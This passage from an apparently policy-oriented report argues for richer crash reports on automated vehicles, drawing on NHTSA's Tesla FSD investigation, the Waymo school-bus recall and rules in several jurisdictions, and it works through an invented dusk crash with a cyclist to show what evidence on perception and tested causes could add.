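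Investigators can separate these explanations if they obtain the system's internal records, as the NTSB did after the Tempe crash. The NTSB, which is independent of both the company and NHTSA, determines the probable cause of a crash and makes recommendations, but it cannot order a recall. NHTSA can enforce safety law. Its defect investigations focus on whether a vehicle poses an unreasonable risk, which it may be able to establish without finding the exact cause of every crash.

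### New US rules on automated driving

NHTSA is also working on performance rules for automated vehicles. Its regulatory agenda entry, *View Rule*, describes a plan to identify "behavioral competencies" and develop objective, repeatable tests for them, along with metrics to predict and track safety. The agency will first ask for public comment. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, aims to complete the requirements before President Trump's current term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

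The plan follows incidents in which Waymo's vehicles drove through construction zones at speed and repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. A behavioural test could check whether a vehicle stops for a school bus under set conditions, and a company could pass or fail it without explaining how the vehicle's perception system works.

In June 2026, NHTSA proposed to drop the requirement for a manual brake pedal in vehicles that people will never drive (Claims Journal, *NHTSA Dropping Manual Brake Pedal Requirement for Fully Automated Vehicles*, 2026). The proposal does not affect what companies must report after a crash.

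### Rules elsewhere

Reporting duties can require a company to notify an authority, to supply data or to explain what went wrong. The US order mainly requires notification, along with some data about the crash.

California's rules for testing automated vehicles went further by covering some failures that did not end in a crash. As the rules stood in 2025, a company had to report within 10 days any collision that caused damage, injury or death. It also had to submit a yearly report of disengagements, in which the automated system was switched off because of a failure or for safety, and describe in plain language what had led to each one. These descriptions could reveal a perception failure, although they came from the company itself. That year, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the disengagement reports with more specific data on events such as system failures and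 hard braking.

In the Australian state of Victoria, companies with a permit for automated driving must also explain the nature of an incident on the Department of Transport and Planning's incident form, even if the incident caused no damage or injury. They must describe its effect on the performance of the automated driving system and any corrective action.

United Nations regulations, which many countries use to approve vehicles, require both notification and data storage. For driver assistance, Regulation 171 requires a manufacturer to notify the approval authority "as soon as practical" about safety-critical occurrences it becomes aware of. This applies if the system was on within the five seconds before the occurrence, and the carmakers' alliance took its proposed window from this rule. Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires vehicles to record when the system was switched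 on or off and when it asked the driver to take over. These records can help establish who was driving, but not which objects the system had detected. A UN working party has also proposed a draft global regulation for automated driving systems, and NHTSA asked for public comment on it to inform the US position.

In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 sets the rules for approving fully automated vehicles. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles in service and report safety-critical occurrences to the authorities. They mainly have to notify and supply data, although a manufacturer that proposes a remedy will usually have to explain the problem it is meant to solve.

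In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes official inspectors, rather than companies, responsible for explaining the causes of incidents. Their investigations aim to reduce future risk without assigning blame, and companies can be required to share data. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

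## What an account of perception could add to an incident report

A useful account of perception would state which road users the system registered before a crash and when, and give the evidence for any suggested cause of an error. NHTSA does not routinely collect this information, but it asks for much of it after it opens an investigation.

### What a regulator could do with it

A regulator could use these accounts to find recurring failures. NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system, shows how slow this can be without them. The investigation began in October 2024 with four reported crashes in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the agency then learned from Tesla's answers of further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never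 detected it. By March 2026, when NHTSA moved the case to a more detailed stage, it had identified nine crashes, one fatal.

If the first reports had listed the objects FSD registered, NHTSA might have noticed the undetected vehicles much sooner. It could also have searched other companies' reports for the same failure. At present, one company might write "low sun", another "camera saturation" and a third "poor visibility" for the same condition, so a search for one phrase would miss reports that use the others.

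News coverage is a poor substitute for mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared 75 autonomous-vehicle incidents from the media with the collision reports that California requires. The pattern of collisions in the mandatory reports changed at five points, and only two of these changes appeared in the media data.

Like the current reports, these accounts would not show which company is worse without data on how much and where each one drives. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) also describes this limit.

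The accounts would also help a regulator choose which crashes to investigate. Suppose two reports describe a car hitting a cyclist in daylight. One system had tracked the cyclist for three seconds without braking, while the other detected the cyclist 0.4 seconds before impact, as soon as the cyclist came out from behind a van. The first crash is more likely to reveal a fault that the company can repair.

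Finally, a regulator could check whether a recall fixes the stated problem. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles because their software could let them drive past stopped school buses. The vehicles had slowed or stopped for a bus and then driven on. Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025), but The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) describes further incidents in January 2026.

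Koopman concludes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the recall did not fully address the issue. The hazard clearly remained, but not every new incident shows that the repaired software failed again. In one of them, the NTSB found, the vehicle stopped and asked a remote assistant whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the vehicle passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. The vehicle also stopped and then drove on in the earlier incidents, so a description of its driving cannot distinguish a software fault from a human mistake. A record of what the system had registered, what it asked and what answer it received could show which one occurred.

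In a more direct check from the FSD investigation, Tesla analysed whether a later update to FSD's detection of poor visibility would have made a difference in the nine crashes. It concluded that the update might have affected three. A regulator that knew only that Tesla had released an update for poor visibility might have assumed it addressed all nine.

### Existing rules and published proposals

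NHTSA's follow-up questions are a good guide to what a regulator needs. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla for these details of each relevant crash, among others:

- the software version, and whether two particular updates were installed
- the number and type of visibility alerts, and the time between the last alert and the crash
- the vehicle's logs, and its video with and without annotations
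- a reconstruction of what the driver's screen displayed, and a picture of the planned path with the relevant road users
- an assessment of whether one of the updates would have improved detection, or an explanation of why Tesla could not make one

NHTSA also asked for the monthly mileage in each driving mode and the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It wanted the expected and actual reduction in crashes from each change to the system.

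California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced new rules in April 2026 that replace disengagement reports with reports of system failures that affect driving. An applicant for a driverless testing permit must give the DMV "a full description of all contributing factors" for each such failure in the previous year, using a fixed electronic template.

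California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the old reports included routine and precautionary interventions and did not provide meaningful safety insights. The new reporting duty applies when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. It may be unclear whether this covers a takeover after the detector misses a cyclist even though every component works as designed.

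Other proposals cover AI systems in general. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a template that could also apply to vehicles. It links an initial report to follow-up and final reports, and reporters mark dates and estimates of harm as known, estimated or unknown. They describe the system's observable behaviour in one field, without causal explanations, and list suspected contributing factors in another. By contrast, *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) proposes a single field for root causes and contributing factors.

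Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, treat possible causes as hypotheses and link each one to the records needed to test it. They propose this for software agents that carry out tasks such as online purchases. They distinguish information that belongs in the report from information that a company should keep for investigators. They also separate errors in observation, understanding, decision-making and action, which correspond roughly to perception, prediction, planning and control in a vehicle.

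Sidhu and colleagues' template does not include whether anyone tested the suspected factors. The research on failure descriptions suggests adding this, because a description can fit a crash without naming its cause. The table separates existing practice, proposals, and what follows from that research.

| Information | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing factors for each system failure | California DMV | Required for driverless testing applications |
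| Software version, alerts, logs and annotated video for each crash | NHTSA | Requested in the FSD investigation |
| Linked reports, and behaviour separate from suspected causes | Sidhu and colleagues | Proposal for AI incidents |
| Records that investigators can request later | Ezell and colleagues | Proposal for AI agents |
| When each sensor registered the road user, and as what | Logs of the Tempe crash | Inference |
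| Whether anyone tested the association and the cause, and on how many cases | Research on failure descriptions | Inference |

### An invented crash at dusk

Suppose a robotaxi hits a cyclist at dusk, and the company writes: "The system failed to see the cyclist because of glare." This sentence does not specify which sensor or program failed. "Failed to see" could mean that the system never registered the cyclist, registered them late or gave them the wrong label. "Because of glare" gives a cause without evidence.

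The company could instead submit the following fields. The first report contains what an engineer can read from the logs and video within five days, and the follow-up adds test results.

| Field | First report, day 5 | Follow-up, day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Software version | Driving software 7.3, camera detector 4.2 | Same versions used in all tests, except for the change described under "Cause" |
| What the logs record | Lidar registered an unknown object 2.6 seconds before impact, 30 metres from the collision point. The software predicted that it would stay still. The camera detector first reported a bicycle at 0.9 seconds (10 metres). Braking began at 0.5 seconds and cut the speed from 12 to 8.5 metres per second. | No change |
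| What the video shows | An oncoming car's headlights cause glare around a cyclist crossing from the right. | No change |
| Who wrote the description | A vision-language model (name and version given), using only the front camera's video and knowing that a crash followed. An engineer checked it against the video. | An engineer wrote the test results. |
| Association | Not tested | Among 400 other cyclists recorded at dusk, the camera detector missed 20 of the 80 with headlight glare (25%) and 32 of the 320 without it (10%). "Missed" means not reported by a distance of 20 metres. |
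| Cause | Headlight glare suspected; not tested | With the glare edited out, the software braked 2.0 seconds before the original impact. With the glare left in but the software changed to use the object's earlier positions, it braked at 1.9 seconds. An unrelated edit of similar size made no difference. |
| Unknown | Why the camera detector reported the bicycle late, and why the software predicted that the object would stay still | Whether the edits would have the same effect in other scenes, and how often this glare occurs where the fleet drives |
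| Preserved data | Reference number and digital fingerprint of the recordings | Edited recordings and test logs added |

The logs alone show that the original sentence was misleading. The lidar registered the cyclist 30 metres before the collision point. At 12 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 7 metres per second squared, the car needed about 14 metres to stop, so it had enough room. But the software treated the cyclist as a stationary object.

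The follow-up supports glare as a cause of this crash but shows that it was not the only one. The car would have braked in time without the glare, or even with it if the software had used the object's earlier positions. A company that acted only on the word "glare" might improve the camera but leave the prediction fault, which could then contribute to a crash in fog.

The association test covers only the camera detector. Lidar may usually compensate for the camera, so the 15-point difference does not show that the robotaxi is more likely to hit cyclists when there is glare.

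The last field lets someone else check the others. A digital fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file changes the code. If the company includes the code in its first report, NHTSA can later confirm that it has received the same recording. Sidhu and colleagues similarly propose that companies store monitoring records in a form that reveals unauthorised changes.

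### Fixed categories and free text

Fixed categories make reports easy to count and compare, while free text can include details nobody anticipated. Sidhu and colleagues list how to balance the two as an open problem.

California's old disengagement reports were harder to analyze because companies chose their own words. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) examined more than 2,500 disengagements from the 2021 reports. The text was often ambiguous because companies gave different levels of detail, so the researchers also studied videos of road tests, many of which included the system's own display of its surroundings and planned path. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) created its own categories of causes because California did not require uniform terms.

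A fixed list can also distort the facts. If a company can choose only one cause for the crash at dusk, it has to leave out either the glare or the wrong prediction. Even glare has more than one source in the framework Williams proposes. The form should therefore allow several answers and include "unknown".

Categories can also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues note that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a list of AI methods drawn up before the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A list based on today's sensors and software modules could have the same problem. A regulator could use the share of reports under "other" to tell when the list needs revision.

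A good form would use both categories and free text. For the crash at dusk, the company could select "registered late by camera", "wrong predicted path" and "headlight glare suspected", then explain the sequence in a few sentences. To check that the two agree, a regulator could have someone read the text without seeing the company's selections and choose categories from it. This would reveal a mismatch if, for example, the company selected "not registered" but wrote that the lidar registered an object 30 metres away.

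The same exercise would test whether the categories are clear. Suppose two people read 100 narratives and sort each into "registered late" or "other", and they agree on 80. If each of them chooses "registered late" 70 times, they would agree on about 58 by chance, since 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52,

where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. An agreement of 80% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. The regulator might need to define "late" more precisely, for example as too late for the vehicle to stop.

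The same company supplies both the text and the categories, so they can agree and still be wrong. Someone has to compare them with the logs to check their accuracy.

### Work, secrecy and liability

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation already objects to the work that crash reporting creates, and it wants any regime that covers most new vehicles to go through formal rulemaking with public comment. A duty to test causes would add much more work. NHTSA expects 3,704 reports a year on driver-assistance systems and estimates two hours for each, or about 7,400 hours in total. If testing a cause took 40 hours, testing the cause of every crash would add about 148,000 hours. Testing only 5% of them would add about 7,400 hours, as much as the reporting itself.

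IIHS points out that the reporting burden depends on both the complexity of each report and the number of crashes that companies must report, and it suggests a simpler procedure for minor crashes. A regulator could similarly require log entries for every serious crash and tests only for the crashes it selects.

Short deadlines are a reason to ask for less in the first report, as Sidhu and colleagues propose. "Not tested" is an acceptable answer on day five. NHTSA gave Tesla almost six weeks to answer its July letter, and told the company to send a partial response by the deadline if it needed more time. But the current order does not require companies to look for new information after the first report, so NHTSA would have to make the follow-up mandatory.

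Companies may also argue that these accounts would reveal trade secrets. Investigations and crash reports already allow redactions. Even Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, which criticises the redactions in crash reports, accepts that some technical specifications may need protection. The time a system first registered a cyclist reveals little about how the detector works, but hundreds of such times might let a competitor estimate its range. A regulator could therefore publish the times in broad bands and keep the exact figures confidential.

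Legal liability is harder to deal with. A company's lawyers may not want an engineer to write "our detector missed the cyclist" while an injured person is considering a lawsuit. Separate fields reduce the problem, because the engineer can report what the logs contain without accepting blame or guessing at a cause. A company might still avoid testing a suspected cause so that it has no damaging result to report. The entry "not tested" would at least show this, and the regulator could then order a test or run one itself. Investigations that don't assign blame, such as those planned in Great Britain, may make companies more willing to explain a failure.

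### Misleading explanations

A company has an incentive to choose a harmless-sounding cause, such as "glare" or "the cyclist appeared suddenly", which shifts the blame to the conditions or the cyclist. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* attributed none of 41 disengagements linked to crashes to a problem with perception, hardware or software. This may be correct, but the paper had to rely on what companies had written. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that the underlying cause of a failure cannot be identified from California's data, but could be with suitable access to the logs.

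Random audits would make misleading accounts riskier for the company. Suppose 10% of a company's accounts conflict with its logs and a regulator checks 30 chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one conflict is

1 − 0.9³⁰ = 96%.

The regulator would need the preserved recordings and the skill to interpret them, but it would not have to check every crash. The audit covers only crashes the company has reported, and NHTSA believes that some relevant FSD crashes may have gone unreported because of limits in how Tesla labelled its data. An auditor should therefore also search the company's raw records for crashes its labels missed.

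Text written by a model creates a different problem, because it can sound certain when there is little evidence for it, as the earlier tests on dashcam clips showed. A company that uses a model to draft hundreds of narratives could fill a database with guesses worded as facts.

The report should therefore name the model and list its inputs, including whether they revealed that a crash followed. The model's text belongs in the field for what the video shows, and only a test result should change the entry for the cause from "suspected". If a company also uses a model to run the test, it should keep the records that Ding and colleagues recommend for audits, such as the prompts, the edited regions and the judging model's explanations. An auditor could then repeat the test instead of relying on a summary.

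### Systems without a separate perception stage

An end-to-end network may not produce a list of objects, in which case the company cannot report when the system registered a cyclist. A rule that required this information would push companies either to guess or to add an object list that has little to do with how the network drives.

The company can instead edit the cyclist out of the sensor recording, rerun the same version of the network and find when the commands begin to differ from the originals. If they first differ 0.6 seconds before impact, the cyclist's presence had no measurable effect on the driving before then, whether the network failed to detect the cyclist or detected them and predicted that they would stop. As with other edits, the company should also test an unrelated change of similar size as a control.

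This test is an inference from the research on edited scenes, and no regulator has made it a reporting requirement. It would give investigators a time to compare with the time of first detection in other systems, although the two measure slightly different things. It would also prevent a company from avoiding questions about perception by choosing a design that keeps no record of it.
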